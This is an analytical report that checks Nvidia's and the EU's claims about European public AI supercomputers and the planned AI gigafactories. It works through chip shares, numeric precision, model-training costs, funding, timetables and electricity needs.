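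Two more contracts followed in the summer, one for MeluXina-AI, with Nvidia chips, and one for LUMI-AI, with the same AMD chip model as Alice Recoque. The next table applies several possible definitions.

| What counts as the buildout | Nvidia's part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI factory contracts by 22 June | 4 of 4 machines | 100% |
| The same plus Alice Recoque | 4 of 5 machines | 80% |
| The same plus Alice Recoque, by budget | €504 million of €859 million | 59% |
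| AI factory contracts by 31 August plus Alice Recoque | 5 of 7 machines | 71% |
| The same, by budget | €584 million of €1,326 million | 44% |
| All 19 factories, if every undecided buyer chooses Nvidia | 17 of 19 factories | 89% |

The last row gives Nvidia its highest share of any row that includes both AMD machines, but that share is still just under 90%. In June, before the Finnish contract, the same assumption would have given 18 of 19, or 95%. Nvidia could have reached "over 90%" that way, but only by counting factories that had not yet chosen their chips.

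Nvidia's share is more likely to exceed 90% if it is measured in AI exaflops. The four EuroHPC machines in its release together have about 219 exaflops for inference. If Alice Recoque were the only competitor, Nvidia's share would stay above 90% as long as that machine had fewer than 24. EuroHPC's announcement puts Alice Recoque at over one exaflop, but that figure is for scientific computing and is a poor guide to its speed in AI.

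The computers already in use have a more even mix of Nvidia and AMD chips. LUMI, which the Finnish factory has been offering to companies since April 2025, runs on AMD CPUs and GPUs, as HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise wins 160m contract* (2020) describes. Its nearly 12,000 GPUs made up almost 40% of the 30,324 in EuroHPC's operational systems in January. Another 27,104 Nvidia chips were being brought into service in JUPITER, DAEDALUS and Arrhenius, which would bring Nvidia's share to about 79%. Companies applying to the Finnish factory today get AMD chips, although older machines hardly belong to a buildout "since last year".

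Nvidia may have used "AI factory" in its own sense, which includes private data centres. The total would then be much larger, and outsiders could not check the percentage without knowing which sites Nvidia counted. For the EU's factories, "over 90%" was defensible in June on a narrow definition. After the Finnish contract, the figure was no longer accurate by number of machines or by budget, unless Nvidia left out both AMD systems.

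### Research queues and commercial services

Public supercomputers suit work that can wait. Their job queues keep expensive hardware busy but can delay results by days. Customers of a commercial AI service expect an answer within seconds at any hour, so the company that runs it has to keep GPUs free for requests, and some will be idle at night.

EuroHPC's access rules make this harder. Playground and Fast Lane grants end after three months and Large Scale grants after a year, but a successful product has to run for as long as customers want it. The two shorter grants also tie the company to a single machine, so it can't switch to another under the same grant if that machine is down for maintenance. A start-up could train its model in Bologna or Stuttgart, but it would have to rent computers elsewhere once it had paying customers.

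The centres are using software to try to narrow the gap. MeluXina-AI will let several customers rent GPUs as a service, each in an isolated environment to protect its data, and will connect to outside cloud providers, according to EuroHPC JU. At HammerHAI, HPE's Morpheus software will set up computing environments for users and manage their workloads (w.media, *HammerHAI Europe’s new AI supercomputer*). Mimer will combine cloud-style access with storage for sensitive data, according to its contract announcement (EuroHPC JU, 2026). These tools make it easier for a company to move its software onto the machines and take it off again when the grant ends.

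HammerHAI and IT4LIA will also have separate sections for inference, so that chips reserved for it can sit idle between requests without holding up training jobs on the rest of the machine. But IT4LIA's inference chips come from Axelera AI, not Nvidia, so a company that trained its model on Nvidia GPUs may have to adapt the model before running it there.

The time limits still apply. EuroHPC says MeluXina-AI is for the "training, testing, and pre-production deployment" of models. Pre-production is the stage before a product goes to paying customers. Luxembourg's planned cloud service may go further, since EuroHPC says it will support the deployment of applications, but EuroHPC does not say on what terms or for how long.

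The factories have good reason to stop short of running finished products at full scale. Doing so for free would undercut Europe's own cloud companies, and a few popular services could take up capacity meant for hundreds of newcomers. A start-up probably needs the most help earlier, when it has no revenue and may not have an engineer who knows how to spread a model over 100 GPUs. The factories' staff can provide that help, which a cheap cloud contract usually doesn't include. The criticism is fair about what the factories can't do, but it is a weaker argument against having them.

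Whether the factories help companies is much harder to judge. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reported on the Commission's wider AI policy. It found outdated and vague investment targets and poor coordination, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. It also criticised the monitoring of EU-funded projects, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*. EuroHPC chose the first AI factories seven months later, so the report did not assess them, but the same weakness in monitoring could affect them.

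EuroHPC is still working out how to measure results. A call for a project to support the factories and antennas, which EU Funding Assistance reproduces, includes the task of identifying and collecting common performance indicators. Hours awarded and projects approved are easy to count but measure only how much computing EuroHPC gave away. To show that the factories made a difference, the indicators would have to cover what companies built with the computing time, how many were still in business a few years later and whether they could have afforded the same computing elsewhere.

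## What the machines are for

In the June release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called AI "the new instrument of science". He said researchers would use the computers to simulate more complex systems, train scientific AI models and build "agentic" workflows, in which AI programs carry out multi-step tasks. Nvidia's examples range from turbine design to quantum physics. These uses place very different demands on a computer.

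### Four kinds of work

A classical simulation uses the laws of physics to calculate how something behaves. Engineers divide an engine or the atmosphere into millions of small cells, and the computer works out how each cell affects its neighbours, one short time step after another. An AI model can learn to approximate the results without calculating the physics. General models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from large collections of text, images and sound. Users then run the finished models, which is called inference.

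| Work | Usual number format | How well a machine built for FP8 and FP4 serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Classical simulation | FP64, sometimes mixed with shorter formats | Poorly, unless the GPUs also have enough FP64 circuits |
| AI approximation of a simulation | 16 or 32 bits | Well, but the simulations that supply the training data may need FP64 |
| Training a general model | 16 bits, increasingly FP8 | Well |
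| Inference | FP8 or FP4 | Very well if many requests arrive together |

### Simulation on chips with little FP64

The B300, the GPU in Barcelona's planned GB300 racks, reaches only 1.2 teraflops in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP64), compared with about 40 for the GPUs on GB200 boards. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that scientists can do without the missing FP64 circuits.

According to *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), one argument people often make for the change is that most simulations spend their time waiting for memory, so faster arithmetic would not help them. Whether this is true depends partly on the GPU. Suppose a program replaces the value in each cell with a weighted average of that cell and its six neighbours, which takes about eight operations. If the GPU reads and writes each value once, it moves 16 bytes per cell.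 At 8 terabytes a second, it can handle 500 billion cells a second, which requires 4 teraflops of arithmetic. The GB200's GPU can do ten times that, so memory is the limit. On the B300, the arithmetic would take more than three times as long as the memory traffic.

The other argument is that short-format circuits can imitate FP64. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, works like long multiplication. Someone who can only multiply two-digit numbers can still work out 4,729 × 6,318 by splitting the numbers into 47, 29, 63 and 18, multiplying the pieces and adding the four products in the right places. In the same way, the GPU splits each FP64 number into short pieces. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) reports matrix multiplication up to 2.3 times as fast as ordinary FP64 on a GB200, with equivalent accuracy. Nvidia added the method to its mathematics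 library in October 2025.

This only helps programs that multiply large, full tables of numbers. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* points out that most other FP64 work can't be rewritten in that form. That includes updates from neighbouring cells like the one above. Nvidia lists climate modelling among the uses of the Barcelona upgrade, but conventional climate programs would do better on the upgrade's GB200 boards, or on the older parts of MareNostrum 5, than on the GB300 racks.

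### AI models that replace some simulations

To build an AI approximation, engineers run a conventional simulation many times with different shapes, temperatures or speeds. They then train a neural network to predict the result from the settings, and the network can estimate a new case in seconds. It is most reliable for cases similar to those in its training data, so engineers still need to check promising designs with the full simulation.

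Generating the training data can take a lot of computing time. The engineering software company Cadence describes a simulation of a complete gas turbine combustor, with more than a billion cells, that took 14 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 7,200 GPU-hours. A EuroHPC Fast Lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours would cover almost seven such runs. A thousand runs would take about a tenth of IT4LIA's yearly capacity. Most developers would use smaller simulations for training, or far fewer large ones.

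The work of training these models makes the advertised speed-ups hard to interpret. NVIDIA's *Spotlight* says the company's Modulus software, a toolkit for AI models of physical systems, sped up Siemens Energy's simulations of power-grid equipment 10,000 times. The headline doesn't say what the speed-up is measured against. Even if the figure is right, engineers save time overall only if they use the finished model often enough to make up for the runs needed to train it.

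### Siemens Energy's 77%

The industrial example in the June release is a conventional simulation. Siemens Energy is adapting its gas turbines to hydrogen, which burns faster and about 200 degrees hotter than natural gas. Nvidia credits the cut of up to 77% to the company's burner-design workflow, but doesn't say what the cut is measured against.

A blog post by Siemens, which makes the simulation software, probably gives the baseline. Siemens Energy's engineers simulated hot gas flowing around a turbine blade with internal cooling channels. They ran the simulation on "120 CPUs", which probably means 120 processor cores, and again on two Blackwell B200 GPUs. The GPUs produced identical results in 77% less time, which makes them about 4.3 times as fast.

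If Nvidia's figure comes from the blade test, Nvidia applied it to the wrong part of the turbine in the release. A burner simulation also has to model the flame, and Siemens notes that combustion cases often have more than ten times as many cells as blade cases, so the speed-up for burners could be larger or smaller. Nvidia may have a separate burner result, but the number, the companies and the software all match the blade test.

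The comparison also favours the GPUs because the CPU cluster is, in Siemens's words, "non-state-of-the-art". A single new server can have more than 120 cores. Siemens doesn't give the cost or electricity use of either system, which a buyer would want to compare. Still, cutting a job to a quarter of the time lets engineers try more designs, whatever the hardware costs. The test is evidence that GPUs are useful in engineering, but it needed only two of them, so it doesn't show that engineers need supercomputers.

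Before making any hardware, the burner project's team worked through about 1,000 design iterations on computers, according to Siemens' *Leveraging the digital thread and additive manufacturing*. The team produced 26 variants of the burner, using 3D printing to build tiny cooling channels into the metal. A modified turbine at a French paper mill then ran on pure hydrogen. The team estimates that it would have managed only a quarter of the variants without 3D printing and Siemens' design software. The case study gives no simulation times and doesn't mention GPUs.

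### Simulating a 50-qubit quantum computer

Nvidia also highlights a record set on JUPITER, the simulation of a universal quantum computer with 50 qubits. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit and can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing its state takes two numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possible outcome of a measurement. Two qubits have four possible outcomes (00, 01, 10 and 11) and so need four amplitudes, three need eight, and 50 need 2^50, or about 1.13 quadrillion.

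Each amplitude is a complex number, which a computer stores as two ordinary numbers. In FP64 each of these takes 8 bytes, so the full description needs 2^50 × 16 = 2^54 bytes, or about 18 petabytes. JUPITER has about 5.2 petabytes of memory across its GPUs and CPUs.

The program can't even use all of that, because it divides the amplitudes equally among the chips, and the number of chips has to be a power of two. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, used 16,384 of JUPITER's nearly 24,000 chips and about 60% of the memory on each. This gave them 2.25 petabytes, exactly an eighth of what they needed. Two of the eight researchers work for Nvidia and the others for the Jülich centre.

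Storing each amplitude in 2 bytes instead of 16 made up the difference. The program uses one byte for the amplitude's size and one for its angle, and adjusts the encoding to suit the calculation. It keeps half of the data in the slower CPU memory and schedules copies to the GPU in advance. In a test on one chip, this was 8.3 times as fast as letting the operating system place the data.

A quantum program consists of steps called gates, most of which change every amplitude. When a gate combines amplitudes on different chips, half of all the data has to cross the network. In the 50-qubit benchmark, about 43 petabytes crossed it in roughly 100 seconds. The result therefore depended on JUPITER's memory and network, which its AI exaflops figure does not measure.

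One byte can distinguish only 256 values, so the compression usually reduces precision. The team chose benchmark gates that avoid this loss, then tested a harder quantum program of 1,001 gates that adds 21,346,502 and 12,207,929. All 25 bits of the sum were right, although a few other values that should have been 0.5 were off by up to 0.02. The addition took JUPITER 33 minutes, or 20 after the researchers renumbered the qubits to reduce network traffic.

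The simulation gives researchers a way to develop quantum programs and check the answers from real quantum computers, some of which have more than 50 qubits but make frequent errors. De Raedt and colleagues report that even adding 4-bit numbers on a chip from the manufacturer IQM succeeds only 70% to 80% of the time. The simulation ran entirely on conventional chips, so it does not show that quantum computers can do anything useful.

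They also write that their simulator "overcomes the exponential scaling" of the problem. This is true only of the running time, which grew slowly because they doubled the number of chips for each added qubit. A 51st qubit would need twice as much memory, which JUPITER doesn't have. Without compression, the limit is 47 qubits in FP64. Other methods have simulated up to 100 qubits, but only for programs with a convenient structure, which is why the record is for simulating a "universal" quantum computer.

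Nvidia's other quantum examples involve CUDA-Q, its software for programs that run partly on a quantum processor and partly on ordinary chips. At CINECA in Bologna, the French company Pasqal is using it to connect a quantum processor, whose qubits are single atoms, to the centre's job queue. In Barcelona, Qilimanjaro has installed an analog quantum computer, which lets a physical system evolve continuously instead of applying separate gates. Qilimanjaro has added CUDA-Q to its programming kit, but in June it was still working to give CUDA-Q users access to the processor. Nvidia speaks of "useful" applications but reports no problem that either machine solved better or faster than a conventional computer. Harold describes the result as "not useful quantum computing yet".

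### Language models from public machines

Researchers have already trained general models on Europe's older public supercomputers, which gives some idea of what the new ones could produce. EuroLLM-22B, from a group of universities and companies led from Lisbon, has 22.6 billion parameters and covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The group trained it on about 4 trillion tokens with 400 of MareNostrum 5's GPUs, according to utter-project's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B*. If the GPUs ran at 30% of their 16-bit peak, training would have taken about 500,000 GPU-hours, or seven to eight weeks. The EuroLLM project, which also produced smaller models, had a grant of 1.68 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5.

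Apertus is a larger Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS trained it on Alps, a public machine outside EuroHPC. According to the project's first report, *Apertus* (2025), the main training run used 15 trillion tokens, about 6 million GPU-hours and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares both with other models that anyone can download. These are three of its tests, all scored out of 100:

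| Model | Developer | General knowledge (MMLU) | Programming (HumanEval) | Translation, EU languages (WMT24++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | European consortium | 69.8 | 53.9 | 83.9 |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | 67.9 | 44.5 | 76.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Ai2, American non-profit | 80.1 | 87.6 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | Mistral, French company | 77.3 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Google | 80.4 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
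| Qwen-3-32B | Alibaba | 84.0 | 75.0 | 81.8 |

EuroLLM-22B is about as good as Google's model at translation but far worse than all four outside models at programming. Its developers ran the tests themselves, though they published results unfavorable to their model.

More computing power did not guarantee a better model. Apertus took about 12 times as many operations to train as EuroLLM-22B but scored lower on all three tests. According to the paper *EuroLLM-22B*, Apertus was the stronger model before the final stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The difference must therefore come largely from that stage, which takes far less computing than the main training run but depends heavily on good examples.

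*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes newer versions of the Swiss group's models that also understand images and sound. The larger model's additional training took about 870 hours on 2,048 GPUs, or 1.8 million GPU-hours. Its score on a test of using software tools rose from 58.0 to 70.1, but its rate of false answers on a set of short factual questions also rose, from 54.0% to 59.6%.

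The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, is unusually good at translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of the Swiss language Romansh. Human graders gave its translations 77.1 out of 100, against 3.5 for EuroLLM-22B and zero for a small Mistral model. Few companies would invest in a language with so few speakers, so this is a good use of a public machine.

Xu and colleagues also reported that each GPU sustained between 195 and 325 teraflops while training the larger model. That is 20% to 33% of the chip's 16-bit peak, but only 5% to 8% of the 4 petaflops that the same type of chip contributes to JUPITER's AI exaflops. Restarts, saving and failures reduced progress by roughly another 30%. For two weeks, the Apertus team could train only at night and at weekends because another project needed all of Alps.

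The new machines will be much faster. Running at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, IT4LIA could repeat the main training run of EuroLLM-22B in about a day and that of Apertus-70B in under two weeks. CINECA is unlikely to give one project every GPU for that long, but a tenth of the machine could train a model like EuroLLM-22B in ten days. Research groups could then try several versions of a model instead of relying on one run.

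Larger projects are under way on the existing machines. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a consortium building open European models, announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. The EuroLLM group planned to use time on JUPITER to start adding speech, images and video in 2026, according to CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*.

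### Blue Swan's planned model

Bavaria wants to use Blue Swan for a similar purpose. Its science minister, Markus Blume, describes the planned foundation model as "independent" and multimodal, meaning it will handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. He names health and robotics as important applications and promises that the model will meet European standards. Nvidia also lists science and public administration as applications and says the models will be open.

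Neither Blume nor Nvidia gave the model's size, training data or release date in the announcement. Running at 30% of their 16-bit peak, Blue Swan's 1,000 GPUs would need about 100 days to match the main training run of Apertus-70B, if they could all work on one model. The distance between Erlangen and Garching makes that difficult, so a smaller model or several specialised ones may be more realistic.

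### Inference that can wait

EuroHPC's time limits and job queues make its machines poorly suited to running a public chatbot, but much inference has no user waiting for a reply. In May 2025 the EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM projects won 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo to generate training text in 40 European languages, according to Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025). *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which seems to have come out of this grant, presents a trillion-token collection translated across 36 languages using Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and LUMI.

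Translating documents in bulk suits a supercomputer. The operator can split the work into thousands of independent jobs, keep every GPU busy with large batches and pause whenever someone else needs the machine. The new GPUs' FP4 circuits could speed this up considerably if the translations remain good enough at that precision. The translations also remain useful after the grant ends, since other groups can use them to train models in languages that have too little text on the web.

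## How large the programme is beside the world's AI computing

The public machines are a small part of Europe's AI computing, and Europe has a small part of the world's. The European total affects how many people in Europe can use AI without relying on computers elsewhere. The size of the largest single site limits which models anyone can train there, because GPUs have to be close together to work on one model. A research group's work depends most on how many GPUs it can use at once, which is usually a small fraction of those in a shared machine.

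### Europe's share of the total

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has 75%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026), an October Associated Press report on a speech by Jensen Huang in Berlin. AP gives no source or method and doesn't say whether "capacity" means chips, speed or electricity. The American figure links only to an earlier AP article about a data-centre investment by Amazon.

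AP's 75% figure matches a result that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, so AP may have been repeating it. If so, the figure is more than a year old and is based on a list of about 500 AI supercomputers, which Epoch thought covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

The share also depends on whether one counts by location or by owner. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that data-centre operators in Europe often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Counting by owner would assign that capacity to the United States.

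Checking the 5% requires a common unit for different chips. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the EU's AI gigafactories provides one, converting every chip into "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is a Hopper GPU). A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 NVL72 rack counts as 3.44 H100-equivalents, and a GPU in a Vera Rubin rack counts as 7.26.

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the seven planned gigafactories would together more than double the EU's AI computing. At their minimum full size they would have a total of 600,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that the EU now has fewer than that. If the EU's current computing were 5% of the world total, the world would have fewer than 12 million H100-equivalents.

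That is hard to believe, because it would make the world's entire stock equal to about six months of Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia takes in about $50,000 per GPU, including networking, its $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to July 2026 represents about 1.8 million GPUs, or more than 6 million H100-equivalents. Either the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing or it already has much more computing than Stan's comparison implies. AP's "Europe" may include Britain, Norway and Switzerland, which would explain part of the gap.

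At the same rate, Nvidia sells about 20,000 GPUs a day. The five machines it described in June have between 12,000 and 14,000, less than one day's sales. If the 800 AI exaflops come from 40,000 Blackwell GPUs, that would be about two days' sales.

### Public machines and private ones

In June 2025, a year before announcing the 35 supercomputers, Nvidia said private companies would provide Europe with more than 3,000 exaflops of computing on its Blackwell systems. It named the French AI developer Mistral, the Italian developer Domyn and the cloud companies Nebius and Nscale as the main buyers. That is almost four times the 800 exaflops announced in 2026, if Nvidia counted both in the same way.

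At 20 petaflops per GPU, 3,000 exaflops would take 150,000 Blackwell GPUs. The release gives numbers for only some of them. Mistral was to start with 18,000 "Grace Blackwell systems", and Nebius and Nscale with 14,000 GPUs in Britain. A Grace Blackwell system can contain one GPU or two, so these first phases total 32,000 to 50,000 GPUs, at most a third of the 150,000. The rest must be in Domyn's machine, whose size Nvidia didn't give, and in later phases. A separate "industrial AI cloud" in Germany was to have another 10,000 GPUs.

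The 3,000 exaflops were planned capacity, and Nvidia did not say in June 2026 how much of it the companies had built. Still, the two releases suggest that private companies will own most of Europe's new AI computing. Mistral's first phase has more GPUs than the five named public machines combined.

### The largest single sites

The American company xAI reports having more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs in its Colossus cluster, according to european.cloud (2026). Even if all of them were H100s, the cluster would be about nine times the size of JUPITER. EuroHPC's power figures for the gigafactories imply 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so Colossus would need about 350 megawatts at that rate. Other American sites are larger. Meta said in 2025 that its Prometheus site, due to start up in 2026, would use more than a gigawatt.

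| Site | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | EuroHPC's estimate |
| IT4LIA | 26,000 to 28,000 | 8,200 GPUs at EuroHPC's scores for Blackwell |
| All five named machines | 38,000 to 48,000 | Same method, at six or more sites |
| Medium gigafactory | 25,000, later 75,000 | Minimum in the tender |
| Large gigafactory | 40,000, later 100,000 | Minimum in the tender |
| Colossus | over 220,000 | Each GPU counted as one H100 |

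IT4LIA will therefore be slightly larger than JUPITER by this measure, and a medium gigafactory could open at about the same size as IT4LIA.

The difference in spending is larger still. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to invest $180–190 billion in 2026 and Meta $125–145 billion, according to european.cloud, which adds that some critics consider the American totals inflated because a few companies are passing money among themselves. Not all of this investment is in AI, but the €30 billion that the EU hopes to raise for all seven gigafactories equals a little over two months of Alphabet's planned investment.

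### How long a large model would take on IT4LIA

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing them for serious dangers. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens. The Swiss model Apertus-70B took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold.

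Nvidia quotes 82 exaflops for training on IT4LIA, which falls to 41 without sparsity. If the GPUs sustain 35% of that peak, the machine does about 1.4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^25 operations would then take about 700,000 seconds, or eight days. In a 16-bit format, it would take 16 days.

The same calculation for the other four machines gives much longer times:

| Machine | Quoted training speed (exaflops) | Days to reach 10^25 operations |
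|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA | 82 | 8 |
| MareNostrum 5 AI upgrade | 20 | 33 |
| Blue Swan | 11 | 60 |
| HammerHAI | 8 | 83 |
| Mimer | 4 | 165 |

These times apply only if one project has the whole machine and nothing breaks. Blue Swan's 60 days also depend on its two sites being able to work as one.

IT4LIA could thus train a model that the law treats as potentially dangerous, but the leading AI companies passed that size years ago. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. IT4LIA would need 13 months to do the same, while Colossus, also running at 35% of its FP8 peak, would need under six weeks. In three months, Colossus could do more than 10^27 operations. The largest training runs of 2026 may well be in that range, though developers rarely publish the figures.

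No ordinary project will get all of IT4LIA for eight days. The run would use about 1.6 million GPU-hours, as much as 32 of EuroHPC's largest Fast Lane grants for companies, and EuroHPC and its national partners would have to agree to stop everyone else's work. Before the run, the operator has to let the jobs already on the machine finish, which leaves GPUs idle as they become free one by one. If a fault then interrupts training, thousands of GPUs are idle at once.

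With a tenth of the GPUs, the run would take about 81 days, which fits within a one-year grant. A public project is more likely to reach 10^25 operations this way. Operators sometimes give one team most of a machine briefly, especially before it opens to other users, but they can't do that for the many months a frontier model would need.

### AI gigafactories

The gigafactories are the EU's attempt to provide computing on a larger scale. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC opened the tender for up to seven of them, in at least seven countries. Industry will build and run the sites, and EuroHPC and national governments will buy part of the computing time.

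The three large sites must each have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the four medium ones at least 75,000. Each newer chip counts as several H100s, so a consortium could meet the higher minimum with about 13,800 GPUs in Vera Rubin racks. Many reports wrongly say that every site must have at least 100,000 chips, and Stan repeats the figure. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) gives the correct ranges for the two sizes but also describes the units simply as chips.

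The tender gives a consortium reasons to build more than the minimum. A large site gets 5 points for 100,000 H100-equivalents in the second phase and 25 points for 200,000. The EU can also contribute more when a consortium spends more, because it pays up to 17% of the spending on computing equipment. At IT4LIA's price of about €36,000 per GPU, the minimum for opening a large site would cost about €420 million, and the EU would contribute at most €71 million of the €200 million it has set aside. To get the full €200 million, the consortium would have to spend almost €1.2 billion.

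#### The money

The usual figure of €30 billion combines up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion that the Commission expects from private investors, according to Quartz (2026). Only a fifth of the public part is firm:

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money for the first phase (committed) | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money for the expansion (conditional) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion |
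| National money, if it only matches the EU's | up to €500 million | up to €1 billion | up to €5 billion |

The €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have not yet agreed on. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution in each phase, so about €2 billion in total is secure for the first phase.

Sites may also be unable to claim some of the conditional money. A large site could get €1 billion from the EU only if its computing equipment cost about €5.9 billion, but EuroHPC JU estimates that the whole investment in a gigafactory, including the building and its operation, would be "at least" €4–5 billion.

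The public bodies pay nothing towards construction in advance. They commit to buying computing time for five years, and payments begin once the site passes a technical audit. The consortium therefore has to raise the money to build, but it can show lenders a guaranteed customer. It also bears most of the risk that other customers don't come.

A gigafactory will run public projects alongside commercial ones. For very heavy work, such as training a large general model, the consortium has to offer public users a "single, undivided allocation", but only on a "best-efforts" basis. A project using all of a full-size large site could match Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute in about 12 weeks.

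In the first phase, half of the public computing time at medium sites and 40% at large ones is for ready-made services, such as models that small firms and public offices can use without writing their own software.

#### The timetable and the bidders

By late October EuroHPC had moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since companies usually submit bids of this size in the last few days.

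On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments had to complete their national budgets before they could commit money. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. No count of the bids for those sites had appeared by 5 December.

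Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain support large sites, according to Haeck. If all five bid separately, at least two will not get one. Agence Europe lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland and France among the countries supporting medium sites.

Spain's bid is for Móra la Nova, a small town in Catalonia. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) names the telephone company Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the AI company Multiverse Computing among the bid's members, and described it in September as far from meeting the deadline. The Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land in November, about two weeks before bids were due, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). Portugal planned to bid with a site at the port of Sines and up to €200 million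 of national money, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). A large site needs that amount for its first phase.

A Nordic and Baltic group wants to spread one gigafactory over Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site it has not yet chosen. Its members are Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Finland supports a medium site, so the group probably has until February. It can't divide the chips evenly, because the tender requires one location to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents. Without this rule, a consortium could combine several ordinary data centres, none of them large enough to train a very large model.

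EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open their sites. The first sites could open at their initial size in the second half of 2028. Once the EU has the money for the expansion, the winners would get another 12 months to complete it. Full-size gigafactories are therefore unlikely before 2029, when the largest American sites will probably be far bigger than they are today.

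### Electricity

A full-size medium gigafactory needs at least 120 megawatts for its computing equipment, and a large one needs at least 150. Together, the seven would need at least 930 megawatts. At that load all year, they would use about 8 terawatt-hours, roughly 0.3% of the EU's electricity consumption. Europe can generate that much more power, but each site also needs a grid connection large enough to deliver its share.

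A gigafactory's location can depend on its grid connection. In Europe's busiest data-centre regions, a new connection of this size can take many years because the grid company may have to build lines and substations first. A consortium with 18 months to open has to choose a place where most of these already exist. Huang presented a modular data centre in Berlin that he said would cut set-up from months to days, but it helps only where electricity is available.

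EuroHPC has made it easier to start by suggesting a first phase of 15 to 30 megawatts for a medium site and 20 to 50 for a large one. If a Blackwell GPU takes about 2 kilowatts, including its share of processors, network and cooling, the IT4LIA machine in Bologna will need about 16 megawatts, roughly the same as the smallest first phases.

The power requirement for full-size sites suits older chips better than new ones. About 21,800 Blackwell GPUs would meet the minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents and use about 44 megawatts, just over a third of the required 120. All 120 megawatts could power about 60,000 Blackwell GPUs, or more than 200,000 H100-equivalents. The tender allows a lower capacity if the bidder can justify it. If a consortium has plenty of money, the grid connection may limit the site's size, and newer chips would provide more computing power within that limit.

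Local opposition is another obstacle. Environmental groups and a trade union have formed a campaign to stop the Móra la Nova site, citing its use of water and power. *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars* (Alexandre, 2026) reports that the site would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes. At about 3,500 kilowatt-hours per home a year, that is a constant 72 megawatts. A large gigafactory at full load would use twice as much, so the estimate may describe an earlier phase or a site that does not always run at full load.

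Electricity also adds to the cost of the smaller public machines. At €100 per megawatt-hour, running IT4LIA at 16 megawatts would cost about €14 million a year, or about €84 million over its six-year contract, on top of a budget of €290 million. The eight-day run to 10^25 operations would use about 3 gigawatt-hours of electricity, costing around €300,000.

### Are the machines too small to matter?

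Critics can make a strong case that the 35 supercomputers will not help Europe compete at the frontier of AI. The five that Nvidia described total 125 exaflops for training, but nobody can train one model on all of them. IT4LIA is the only one of the five that could perform even 10^25 operations within a month. The frontier also keeps advancing during the two years it takes to buy a public machine and the several more that the machine has to run.

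Many people in the industry see a lack of computing power as Europe's main problem. "The big bottleneck is compute," Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment firm General Catalyst told reporters before Huang's speech in Berlin. Her firm invests in AI companies, which would benefit from more computing power, though she may still be right.

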